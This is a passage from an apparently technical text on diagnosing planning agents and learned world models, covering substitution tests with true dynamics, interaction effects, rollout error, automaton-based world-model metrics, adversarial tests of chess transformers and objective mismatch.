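Each figure is an average over 1,000 episodes, with a standard error of about 1.5. The oracle beat the ideal observer by only 4.1 points, so knowing the chemistry in advance helps little more than inferring it perfectly in this game, unlike in the two-pull lever room. The trained agent closed about 8% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer in 3D and 7% in the symbolic version, so simpler observations and actions made no measurable difference.

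The agent's behaviour gave a first clue to what was wrong. The ideal observer used fewer potions as the trials went on, as one would expect from a player that no longer needs to experiment, but the V-MPO agent did not cut down. Wang and colleagues then worked out what an ideal observer would have concluded from the V-MPO agent's own actions and their results. Few chemistries remained possible, so the agent had produced the evidence it needed but failed to use it.

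They then trained new copies of the agent with extra inputs. In the symbolic version, a copy that received a description of the current chemistry scored close to the ideal observer. A copy that received the correct belief state (the set of chemistries still possible) scored somewhat lower but far above the unaided agent, and it did reduce its potion use over the episode. So in this version, the agent could plan well enough once it had the right beliefs.

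In 3D, the same aids raised the score much less. Wang and colleagues thought the agent might be unable either to carry out the long sequences of hand movements or to connect the chemistry to what it saw. To find out which, they gave the 3D agent the symbolic observations alongside the images. With no information about the chemistry, this agent still scored close to the random heuristic. When it also received the chemistry or the belief state, its score rose to about the level of the symbolic agent with the same aid. The agent still had to steer the hand through the 3D scene, so the long movements could not have been the main obstacle. Without the symbolic observations, it had been unable to link a statement about red potions to the red potion in the image.

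In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues made the agent predict, during training only, how many stones and potions of each kind were on the table and which chemistry was in force. Predicting the objects helped more than predicting the chemistry. With this extra training, the symbolic agent approached the ideal observer's score without any aid during the test. The network could therefore infer the chemistry, but training on reward alone had not taught it to. A substitution test can show that a trained agent lacks a skill, but not whether its design or its training is the cause.

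A later agent did much better on the symbolic version. Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to predict the next observation and reward from a million episodes of random play, a thousandth of the number the V-MPO agent had needed. Their agent chose its actions by searching a tree of predicted futures, which it built one branch at a time. With 100 branches per move it scored 79.3, far below the random heuristic. Its score rose to 161.8 with 500 branches, 207.1 with 1,250, and 251.5 with 10,000, which is about three quarters of the way from the random heuristic to the ideal observer.

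The learned model was the same in all of these runs, so the whole rise from 79.3 to 251.5 came from the search. A tester who saw only the first figure could easily have blamed the model. The tester could run the same search on Alchemy's true rules to find out how much of the remaining gap is due to the model.

### Why testing one aid at a time can miss the fault

The 3D Alchemy agent did not improve when given only symbolic observations, improved moderately when given only the chemistry, and improved a great deal when given both. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present. The following invented figures, which show how to measure an interaction, are the percentages of episodes in which an imaginary agent succeeds.

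| | Ordinary observations | Simple observations |
|---|---|---|
| No hypothesis supplied | 40% | 45% |
| True hypothesis supplied | 55% | 92% |

Suppose the tester tries each aid separately but never tries both together. Simple observations add 5 points and the true hypothesis adds 15. If the two effects were independent, both aids together would give about 60%. The tester would conclude that perception is nearly sound and that inference matters somewhat, and would blame the planner for most of the remaining failures.

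The fourth cell, where the agent has both aids, shows that this is wrong. The agent succeeds 92% of the time, so the planner can account for at most 8 points of failure under those conditions. Adding the separate effects of the two aids predicts only 60%, which leaves an interaction of 32 points. Simple observations raise success by 5 points without the hypothesis and by 37 points with it. Adding the effects as log-odds instead of percentages also predicts 60%, so the choice of scale does not explain the interaction.

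Interactions like this are common when each stage depends on the one before. To open the north door, an agent must both see which key is red and know that the red key opens that door, so helping with one doesn't work if the agent can't do the other. The opposite also occurs, where either aid is enough by itself and the second adds nothing. In Alchemy, symbolic observations added little once the 3D agent had been through the extra prediction training.

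Testing every combination soon requires many runs, since four aids have sixteen combinations. A smaller design tests the agent with no aids, with each aid alone, with all of them, and with all but one, which makes ten conditions for four aids. The runs with all but one are the most useful for finding interactions, because they show how much each aid helps when the agent already has the others. In the invented example, taking simple observations away from the fully aided agent lowers its success from 92% to 55%, a drop that is easy to detect.

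Interactions also need more data than single effects, because the estimate combines the noise of four cells. With 100 independent episodes per cell, the interaction in the table has a standard error of 9 points, so an estimate of 32 points is clearly different from zero. The 5-point gain from simple observations has a standard error of 7 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. If the fully aided agent had succeeded 70% of the time, the interaction would have been only 10 points, and the tester would need about 740 episodes per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the same starting positions and random seeds in all four cells usually reduces the standard errors and the number of episodes needed.

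### True dynamics in learned planners

Several papers from 2026 made similar substitutions in robots and simple moving agents that plan with a latent world model. The model, LeWM, has an encoder that compresses each image into a vector of numbers (the latent) and a predictor that estimates the next vector after an action. The tester specifies the goal with a picture. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, predicts the vector each would lead to, and ranks the sequences by cost, the distance between that vector and the goal's vector. It then samples 300 more that resemble the best 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

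Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, replaced the predictor with the real simulator and kept the encoder, cost function and number of samples the same. Success went from 87.7% to 85.5% in Two-Room, where a dot has to pass through a doorway into the next room, and from 66.2% to 76.8% in OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a block to a target. Each figure covers 600 episodes, so the fall in Two-Room is within the noise, while the rise in OGBench-Cube is about four standard errors if the episodes are independent. Perfect prediction thus removed a little under a third of the failures in OGBench-Cube and none in Two-Room.

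Gao and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the search. In 86 of the 87 failed episodes in Two-Room, and 127 of 139 in OGBench-Cube, none of the sequences the planner sampled reached the goal at either of the two points where it made a plan. They add a second network, trained on demonstrations, which starts the search from the actions of a similar demonstration and also contributes to the cost function. With the original learned predictor, success rose to 99.2% in Two-Room and 94.7% in OGBench-Cube.

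You, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied the same world model and argue in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* that the cost is at fault instead. They placed the dot at every possible position in Two-Room and found that the straight-line distance between vectors was a good guide only near the goal. Some positions far from the goal had a misleadingly low cost, and the dot got stuck there. Their alternative cost links 5,000 vectors from the training data to their close neighbours and measures the shortest path through this network. For goals 75 steps away, changing only the cost raised success in Two-Room from 27% to 95%.

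They also crossed the two costs with the two predictors, which gives a measured version of the invented table. These are the results for moving a block to a goal 100 steps away:

| | Learned predictor | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line cost | 31% | 38% |
| Shortest-path cost | 50% | 74% |

Swapping in the true dynamics added 7 points with the original cost function and 24 with the better one, so a tester who made only the first change would have underestimated the benefit of better prediction. In all nine combinations of task and distance, making both changes together gained more than the sum of the separate gains. The individual figures are rough because each combination used only 100 pairs of start and goal and a single random seed.

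Either the search or the cost could explain why no sampled sequence reached the goal. Gao and colleagues report that when the samples included any successful sequences, about 93–95% of the samples were successful. Random first guesses are unlikely to succeed that often, which suggests that the samples were counted late in the search. By then, a misleading cost could already have steered them away from the goal.

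Gao and colleagues also found that the cost almost always ranked a successful sequence first when there was one. The cost could still be at fault, because a sequence that reaches the goal ends in the region where straight-line distance works well, and the errors arise in comparing sequences that all fall short. Evidence from larger searches points to the cost as the faulty part. In experiments by You and colleagues, sampling four times as many sequences raised success with the straight-line cost by at most 3.2 points. A tester could check more directly by counting successful sequences in every round of the search. If some appear early and then vanish, the cost is causing the search to discard them, and if none ever appear, the search is starting in the wrong place.

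Each remedy nearly solves Two-Room for nearby goals, although the two papers used different test episodes. A large gain from repairing one part therefore doesn't prove that it was the only faulty part, since improving another part might have compensated for its fault.

Correct predictions can even make an agent worse. You and colleagues found that, with the straight-line cost, true dynamics lowered success in Two-Room by 5 to 8 points. At the shortest distance, the planner with true dynamics failed on 16 of 100 pairs, 11 of which it had solved with the learned predictor. In all 11, the dot stopped beside the doorway, where moving towards the goal would first have raised the true cost. They suggest that errors in the learned predictor sometimes made the planner underestimate the cost of the right move. Two faults were partly cancelling out, and removing one exposed the other. When a correct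 component lowers the score, the tester should look for a fault elsewhere before concluding that the substitution went wrong.

The substitution can also go wrong. To score a sequence with true dynamics, the program copies the simulator's current state into a second simulator, carries out the actions there, and encodes the final image. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, copying the visible state did not restore the physics engine's internal state, so You and colleagues had to reset the second simulator and replay every action since the start of the episode. Gao and colleagues left Push-T out because of a problem with its physics. A tester can catch such errors by running one recorded sequence in both simulators and checking that they end in the same state. The method is also slow because each plan requires 9,000 simulated sequences (30 rounds of 300 samples).

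### True states instead of images

In the experiments of Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, the substitution was for the encoder. They trained predictors directly on the simulator's true state, such as the positions and angles of the objects, and compared them with models that learn from images. All the models learned from recordings of one task and then had to plan for new goals in the same environment. The table gives success rates for LeWM and for a true-state predictor with the same kind of network:

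| Task | LeWM, from images | Predictor given true states |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T (move without touching the block) | 27.3% | 100% |
| Stack-T (requires contact with the block) | 46.0% | 70.7% |
| Cube (training task) | 30.7% | 30.0% |

Using true states removed the whole loss in Avoid-T, which suggests that the problem lay in how LeWM represents images. In Stack-T, it removed only part of the loss. The new goal might have been harder to plan for, but the true-state predictor's error over five simulator steps was also 476 times its error on Push-T, compared with 1.2 times for Avoid-T. The predictor had learned how the agent moves through free space, but had learned less well what happens when the agent touches the block in unfamiliar ways. In the other environments too, success held up in free space and fell where the new goal required contact.

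The Cube row shows a limit of this method. True states did not help there, and two other image-based models, with success rates of 60.0% and 72.7%, did far better than any of the three true-state predictors, which ranged from 20.7% to 30.0%. Nam and colleagues point out that the models differ in more than their inputs, and that a representation can contain all the facts and still be hard to plan with. There is reason to suspect the second problem here, because these planners measure distance to the goal in whatever representation they are given, so changing the representation also changes what the planner minimizes. The true state in Cube includes the block's orientation and the gripper's velocity, which affect this distance but don't count towards success, so the planner may have been trying to match them unnecessarily.

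### What else an aid can change

The tester could replace the latent planners' learned predictors with the true dynamics at test time because the planners use their predictors each time they make a plan. Alchemy's trained agent had no input for a chemistry, so Wang and colleagues had to train a new agent for each aid. They were therefore comparing agents with different training, and an agent that always receives the chemistry has no reason to learn to find it. The agent that received the chemistry neither reduced its potion use over the episode nor narrowed down the possible chemistries as effectively as the one that received the belief state. Both results make sense for an agent that already knows the rules, but they mean that its behaviour doesn't show how the original agent explores.

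Two controls help with this. One is to train another agent with an extra input of the same size that contains no useful information, which reveals any gain that comes merely from a larger network or a different training run. The other is to give the aided agent a false hypothesis at test time. If its score does not fall, it is ignoring the input, and the tester can't draw conclusions about its inference from a small gain with the true hypothesis. Language models need no retraining, so the first control is a prompt with an equally long but irrelevant statement. The second control is especially important for them because they may ignore a hypothesis in their prompt. Training runs vary, so the tester should train several copies for each condition. Wang and colleagues used five to eight.

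An aid can also replace more than the part the tester means to replace. The belief state that Wang and colleagues supplied came from an updater that had the rules common to all chemistries built in, kept a record of every earlier experiment and combined the results correctly. The unaided agent might have lacked any one of these abilities, and the gain does not show which. Wang and colleagues found separate evidence about knowledge of the rules by comparing the agent's choices with two simple models of play, only one of which included the fact that potions come in opposite pairs. The model without this fact fitted the unaided agent better, while the model with it better fitted the agent that had the belief state. To isolate memory, a tester could give the agent a plain list of its past actions and their results, and leave the updating to the agent.

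Giving the agent the true dynamics carries a similar risk when part of the state is hidden. In a copy of the lever room's simulator, B is already set as the lever that controls the door, so a planner that tries out pulls in the copy will find that B works best without having learned it from evidence. The tester has then given the agent the true hypothesis along with the dynamics. To avoid this, the tester should choose the controlling lever for each simulated run by sampling from the agent's own belief state. The planner then gets exact predictions for each hypothesis but no information about which one is true.

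Even a clean substitution shows only what the agent can do with a right answer. The symbolic Alchemy agent played almost as well as the ideal observer when it was given the chemistry, while a similar agent without it played little better than chance. But an agent that is given the hypothesis "B controls the door" doesn't have to think of the hypothesis, choose a pull that would test it, or decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. To measure those abilities, the tester has to withhold the answer and let the agent look for it.

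## Comparing a learned world model with the true environment

Replacing an agent's learned world model with the true dynamics shows how many of the agent's failures the model causes, but not what the model gets wrong. To find that out, the tester has to compare the model's predictions with what the environment does. The simplest comparison needs only recordings of the environment. Checking whether the model has the right states and rules requires a formal description of the environment's states and rules, and checking whether its predictions lead to good decisions requires a simulator that the tester can return to the same state hundreds of times. These further checks are often necessary because a model can predict recordings very well and still have the wrong rules or cause bad decisions.

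### One-step error and rollout error

To measure one-step error, the tester gives the model the true state and an action, then compares the predicted next state with the real one. To measure rollout error, the tester gives the model the true state only at the start. The model then predicts each later state from its own previous prediction, while the environment carries out the same actions. The usual score for both is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the predicted and real states.

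Planners depend on rollouts, but developers typically train world models to reduce one-step error, as *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out. How much this matters depends on what later steps do to an existing error. Suppose the model adds a new error of size $\varepsilon$ at every step, and each step multiplies the error already present by $\lambda$. If all the errors point the same way, the total after $H$ steps is

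$$e_H = \varepsilon\,\frac{\lambda^H - 1}{\lambda - 1}$$

or $\varepsilon H$ if $\lambda$ is exactly 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error after 90 steps is 0.10 if $\lambda$ is 0.9, 0.90 if $\lambda$ is 1, and about 16 if $\lambda$ is 1.05. A ball settling at the bottom of a bowl has a $\lambda$ below 1, because it ends up in the same place wherever it started. A pencil balanced on its tip has a $\lambda$ above 1. One-step error is the same in all of these cases, so it can't show how far ahead an agent can safely plan.

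Random environments need a different comparison. If B is the controlling lever and the tester pulls it ten times, even a perfect simulation has only a 2% chance of reproducing the recorded sequence of openings. The tester should compare frequencies over many rollouts, or check the probability the model assigned to what happened. Squared error is also misleading because it can favor predicting an outcome that never occurs. If a ball always bounces left or right, with equal probability, predicting that it goes straight ahead gives the lowest squared error on average.

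Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, removed this problem by using deterministic worlds. They built ten small physics tasks, such as free fall, a swinging pendulum, a rolling body and an elastic collision, each meant to involve as few physical rules as possible. In a game like Minecraft, gravity, block shapes and the player's actions all affect the outcome, so one can't tell from a wrong prediction which rule the model has broken. The SmallWorlds models receive the full physical state, including velocities, so their errors cannot come from poor vision.

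Li and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the same randomly collected episodes, gave each model ten true steps, and measured the mean squared error (MSE) of its predictions over the next 90. RSSM is the world model inside DreamerV3. Diffusion Forcing generates a whole sequence by removing noise from it, and MoSim learns how fast each quantity changes. The last column gives the results of the same test on an Atari game.

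| Model | Spin | Rolling | Circular motion | Rotation | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 341.6 | 0.026 | 0.823 | 0.084 | 1,094.9 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.014 | 0.978 | 0.023 | 545.7 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 2.32 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 332.8 |
| MoSim | 0.632 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 | 0.0000001 | 2,683.9 |

MoSim was the most accurate model in three of the four physics tasks and the least accurate in Pong. Li and colleagues suggest that learning rates of change works well for smooth physical motion and badly for the abrupt changes of a video game. They also describe the transformer as consistently better than the RSSM, but the transformer did slightly worse on circular motion.

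These numbers can be compared only within a column, because MSE depends on the units and on how fast things move. The transformer's errors of 64 on spin and 0.014 on rolling therefore do not show that spin was thousands of times harder. To compare tasks, a tester can divide each error by that of a trivial model that predicts no change.

Changes in error over time also need careful interpretation. MoSim's error was low at first but grew exponentially with rollout length, which Li and colleagues attribute to its computing each state from the previous one alone. The other models' errors grew less, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were better, since a model that always predicts the average state also has a flat error curve. On the spin task, the error even fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

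An isolated task shows where a model fails, and a conserved quantity can then show which rule the model has wrong. Suppose a ball should bounce without losing energy, but the model makes it 0.5% too slow after each bounce. The one-step error is zero while the ball is in the air and tiny when it hits the ground, but after 20 bounces the predicted ball rises to only 82% of the correct height. The energy of the predicted states drops at every bounce and stays level in between, which shows that the error is in the model's collision rule and not in its handling of gravity.

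A latent world model can reach almost zero prediction error by encoding every image as nearly the same vector. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that removing the training term that prevents this cut the prediction error of LeWM, the latent world model from the planning experiments above, by four orders of magnitude, but also lowered its success rate on every task. Testers therefore shouldn't compare latent errors between models with different encoders.

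### Whether the model has the right states

Suppose a robot starts in the first of four rooms in a row and can move east (E) or west (W) until it meets an end wall. This is a small finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for which moves each state allows and where they lead. The histories E and EEW both take the robot to room 2, while EE takes it to room 3. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. The robot can make the same sequences of moves after E as after EEW, but not after EE, because the wall would then block the second of two more steps east.

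A test that checks only the next move cannot separate room 2 from room 3, since both allow E and W. The shortest sequence that separates them is EE. The most common test of sequence models has this weakness, because it measures how often the predicted next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random without tracking the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. So although a model whose next-move predictions are exactly right in every state has recovered the whole automaton, one that is 99% right may have recovered none of it.

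Vafa and colleagues instead look at what they call the boundary between two states. It contains every sequence that the first state allows and the second does not, cut off at the move where they differ. For rooms 2 and 3, the boundary sequences of up to four moves are EE, EWEE and WEEE. Their distinction measure takes two histories that lead to different states and gives two scores:

- Recall is the share of the true boundary sequences that the model allows after the first history and not after the second.
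- Precision is the share of the model's own boundary sequences that really do separate the two states.

Their compression measure takes pairs of histories that lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. A pair scores 1 if the model does and 0 if it does not.

A tester needs both measures. A model that allows every move after every history scores a perfect 1 on compression and 0 on distinction recall. A model that counts moves and ignores their direction can separate E from EE, but it places the robot in room 4 after EEW, so it fails compression on E and EEW.

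Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each route was a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and one from random walks. All three produced valid routes between new pairs of places at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. The last two columns of the table show how often routes stayed valid when the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

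| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

All three models had scores that round to 100% on the next-turn test, but the new measures separated the model that could handle detours from the two that could not. This suggests that the measures predict robustness, though only three models were compared. Distinction tracked robustness more closely than compression did, because the random-walk model failed the compression test half the time but still handled nearly every detour until detours became very frequent. When the tester changed 75% of turns, 74% of the model's routes were valid.

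One weakness of the method is that it needs a cutoff for which moves count as allowed, because a language model gives almost every move some probability. Vafa and colleagues used 0.01. A model trained on shortest routes could well give a legal but roundabout turn a lower probability than that, and the test would then treat an unlikely turn as one the model rules out. The detour experiment avoids this problem because it uses only the turns the model rates most likely. The two shortest-route models failed that experiment badly too, so the cutoff alone does not explain their low scores.

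Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets in physically impossible directions. To check whether random errors could explain this, they took correct routes and added random errors at the model's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not random.

The measures also work on language models that a tester can only prompt. In a puzzle about seating three people, GPT-4 solved every fully specified case but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. The larger limitation is that the method needs a deterministic environment with a known, finite set of states.

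### Searching for a sequence that breaks the model

An average over random histories can miss rare failures, so another approach is to search for them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) tests whether a chess model is sound, meaning that the move it chooses is legal after every legal history. The method needs a program that checks legality, but no automaton or cutoff.

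The attacker plays White. On each turn, it checks every legal move and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The model replies with its most probable move, and the attack succeeds if that move is illegal. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 small transformers on different sets of games and attacked each one from 1,000 openings.

The models trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in ordinary test games. If errors were independent, the lower figure would mean an illegal move in only about 16% of games with 70 replies. But the attack caused an illegal move in 97.2% of games against a model trained on ten million random games. Random legal moves did so in 67.3% of games against the same model, and Vafa and colleagues' "adversarial detours", which always take the move to which the model assigns the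 lowest probability, did so in 51.6%. An unlikely move leads to an unfamiliar position, but the model may still reply with a legal move.

A model trained on 16 million human games looked much safer, because the attack succeeded just under 40% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model was steering games towards familiar positions, because it had learned to play good moves as well as legal ones. They tested this by starting games with 60 random legal moves, and the attack then succeeded 86.4% of the time. A tester should therefore vary the starting states before concluding that a model has learned the rules.

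Some of the failures had a simpler cause, the length of the game. The training games were at most 150 moves long, and many models became extremely unreliable beyond that point. It would be sensible to count these failures separately, since being unable to handle long sequences is a different fault from not knowing how the pieces move.

The chess models also show why recovering a state from a network's internal activity is weak evidence that the network uses that state. Balogh and Jelasity trained a classifier, called a probe, to recover the board from each model's internal activity. They then used an attack to make the recovered board as wrong as possible. When the attack did force an illegal move from the model trained on ten million random games, that move was legal on the recovered board in only 14% of cases. The recovered board usually contained enough information to rule out the move,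 but the model played it anyway.

An attack can prove that a model is unsound but not that it is sound, because a better attacker might succeed where one has failed. Soundness is only half of what Vafa and colleagues measure. A model that recognized only a few legal moves in each position could be sound, but it would be useless for predicting an opponent because it would treat most legal moves as impossible.

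Both tests require the model's own output to be something like a list of legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa and others, 2025) later proposed an inductive-bias probe for models where this comparison is difficult. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to arrive at when the data leave several possibilities open. The tester creates many small datasets consistent with the supposed world model, fits the trained model to each one, and studies how the model extrapolates to new inputs.

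In the four rooms, the tester might invent a label for each room, show the model that E has the label "red", and ask for the label of EEW. The model could give another answer consistent with the data, but if it represents both histories as room 2, it should tend to answer "red". The tester repeats this with many invented labels, because one correct extension could be luck. The tester can also use this method when the supposed rules are laws of physics. For example, a model trained on planetary orbits should extend new data in ways that fit Newtonian mechanics.

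### Scoring world models written as programs

When the world model is a program that gives probabilities, two more direct tests are possible. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) call them state ranking, which checks whether the model gives the true next state a higher probability than false ones, and state fidelity, which measures how close the states it generates are to the true ones. They used both tests in a version of Crafter, a survival game with a good deal of chance. Their system, OneLife, watches a single episode, has a language model write many small rules as code, and then learns how much weight to give each rule.

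For state ranking, the tester takes a real transition and makes false copies of the next state, each of which breaks a rule of the game. One copy might contain a stone pickaxe that the player lacked the materials to make. The model then ranks the true state among 7 to 11 candidates. For state fidelity, the tester counts the edits needed to turn the predicted state into the real one.

| World model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
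|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder (one deterministic program) | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's rules, PoE-World's weighting method | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's rules, no learned weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. PoE-World's weighting method needed less than a tenth as many edits as the random model, but ranked the true state first hardly more often. This is because a game state has over 100 entries, and most of them stay the same from one step to the next. A program can get nearly all of them right by copying the previous state, without modelling what a pickaxe requires. Learned weights made no real difference to OneLife's fidelity but improved its ranking, which is further evidence that a tester needs both scores.

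OneLife's ranking score of 18.7% is higher than the other methods' scores and better than chance, but it is far from showing reliable knowledge of the rules. Picking one of the 7 to 11 candidates at random would succeed between 9% and 14% of the time. The scores also depend on how the tester chooses the false states. Any model can reject absurd ones, while even a perfect model cannot reject those that differ from the truth only in something random, such as which way a zombie steps.

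Khan and colleagues then tested whether OneLife could choose between plans. For each of three scenarios, they wrote a good plan and a bad one, ran both in the game and in the learned model, and compared the rewards. The good plan had the higher reward in the learned model in all three scenarios. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is only a modest success. In a scenario about fighting zombies, crafting a sword first raised the damage rate from 1.0 to 2.0 in the game, but only from 1.67 to 2.03 in the learned model. The model ranked the two plans correctly but greatly underestimated the benefit of the sword.

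### Why the most accurate model may not be the most useful

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls the general problem "objective mismatch". A world model is trained to maximize the likelihood of the observed next state, in the hope that the agent will then do its task well. In the paper's experiments, higher likelihood did not always go with better task performance. A model may need to be accurate only in the states that matter for a task, and a model that is accurate on average may be wrong in those states.

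The planner can make a model's errors more harmful by steering towards states that the model overrates, even when there are only a few of them. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that an agent may also act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey many proposed remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but still describe the best way to learn a model as an open question.

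One response is to change what counts as a correct model. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A value function $v$ estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from each state, and a policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action. The Bellman update recalculates the value of a state from the reward there and the values of the states that may follow:

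$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $p$ gives the model's probabilities for the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The model affects the update only through $r$ and $p$, so an error in the model that leaves this sum unchanged does not affect the update.

Suppose the lever room has a clock on the wall. A model that always predicts that the clock shows noon will have a large error in its images, but if rewards and values depend only on the door, it gives the same Bellman updates as the true room. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that training for general accuracy can lead a model to represent irrelevant parts of the environment. If the agent later earns a reward for opening the door at three o'clock, the value function depends on the clock and the model is no longer equivalent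 to the true room. Adding policies or value functions to the chosen set can only rule out more models, so a tester has to decide which future tasks the set should cover.

### Separating the errors that change a decision

A planner only has to pick the best plan, which it can do without the exact outcome of each one. Min and colleagues therefore divide a world model's error into a part that is the same for every plan and a part that differs between plans.

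Suppose a robot on a line is trying to reach position 10 and can choose between three plans, which would actually take it to positions 2, 4 and 6. One model predicts 5, 7 and 9. Every prediction is too high by 3, so its mean squared error (MSE) is 9, but a robot using it would still correctly choose the third plan. Another model predicts 5, 4 and 3. Its MSE is only 6, but a robot using it would choose the first plan, which actually ends furthest from the goal.

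If $d_i$ is the error for plan $i$ (its predicted outcome minus its real one) and $\bar{d}$ is the average of these errors over all $n$ plans, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|d_i\|^2 = \|\bar{d}\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|d_i - \bar{d}\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the shared error, and the second is what Min and colleagues call the action-relative error. The model that predicts 5, 7 and 9 has only shared error, and the model that predicts 5, 4 and 3 has only action-relative error.

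Shared error can still change a decision. If the goal is at 5, an agent using the model that predicts 5, 7 and 9 chooses the first plan, which actually ends at 2. Either of the other plans would have ended only 1 away from the goal. Whether a shared error matters depends on its direction relative to the goal and the differences between plans, so its size alone is a poor guide.

To measure both parts, Min and colleagues ran 300 different action sequences from the same simulator state and compared the real outcomes with the predicted ones. They repeated this from 256 starting states in each of the tasks Push-T, Two-Room, Cube and Reacher (where a jointed arm has to reach a target position). Four kinds of world model scored the same 300 sequences, for 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time, and checked how well the model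 ranked the sequences and how good its top 30 were.

Shared error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the action-relative part gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting only the shared part, although it left more total error. These results remained clear after adjusting for 80 comparisons. In the other ten combinations, the shared error was not the larger part or at least one of the differences was too uncertain to call. Correcting the shared part did not clearly give better decisions in any of those ten.

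The most striking case comes from an earlier run with 64 starting states. For DINO-WM on Reacher, correcting the shared part of the error removed 92% of the squared error but raised the rank correlation with the real results only from 0.633 to 0.635. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.) Correcting the remaining 8% raised the correlation to 0.836.

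Action-relative error can also fall without the model getting better at predicting what actions do. A model that poorly predicts the differences between actions can reduce its squared error by predicting nearly the same effect for all of them. Min and colleagues divide the action-relative error by the size of the real differences, so a model that predicts no difference scores 1. DreamerV3 on Push-T predicted differences of the right overall size but mostly in the wrong direction, and scored 1.34. When Min and colleagues trained LeWM further on Push-T to reduce squared error, the size of its predicted differences over 20 steps shrank from 71% to 25% of the real ones, while their direction did not measurably improve. Testers should therefore report size and direction separately.

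### Finding where the ranking goes wrong

A bad ranking can come from the predictions or from the function the planner uses to score them. To separate the two, Min and colleagues ranked the same 300 candidate sequences twice, first from LeWM's predicted outcomes and then from its encoding of the real outcomes. Unlike the tests in the previous section, which swapped in the true dynamics, this keeps the candidates fixed, so any change must come from the scoring. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the real distance to the goal, averaged over 64 starting states.

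| Task | Predicted outcomes | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| Push-T | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| Two-Room | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, the encoder and the cost function rank plans almost perfectly when the predictions are right, so nearly all of the loss in performance comes from prediction errors. On Cube, replacing predictions with real outcomes doesn't help any of the five kinds of model tested, so the fault lies in the encoding or in how the planner measures distance to the goal. Two-Room falls in between, which fits the finding by You et al. that straight-line distance between vectors is a poor guide when the goal is far away.

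The Cube result seems to conflict with that of Gao and colleagues, whose planner improved on a similar task when it had the true dynamics. The choice of candidate plans may explain the difference. Min and colleagues took theirs from the last round of LeWM's search, when the planner has already discarded the plans it scored poorly and the rest are much alike. True dynamics might help earlier in the search but make no difference by the end.

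The choice of candidate plans affects how the error divides between the shared and action-relative parts. When Min and colleagues used four more varied action sequences per start, the action-relative part was larger in 15 of 16 combinations, whereas the shared part was larger in 14 of 16 with the less varied sequences. This makes sense because similar plans have mostly the same errors. "Most of the error is shared" therefore describes a model together with a set of plans, and a tester who reports such a figure should say where the plans came from.

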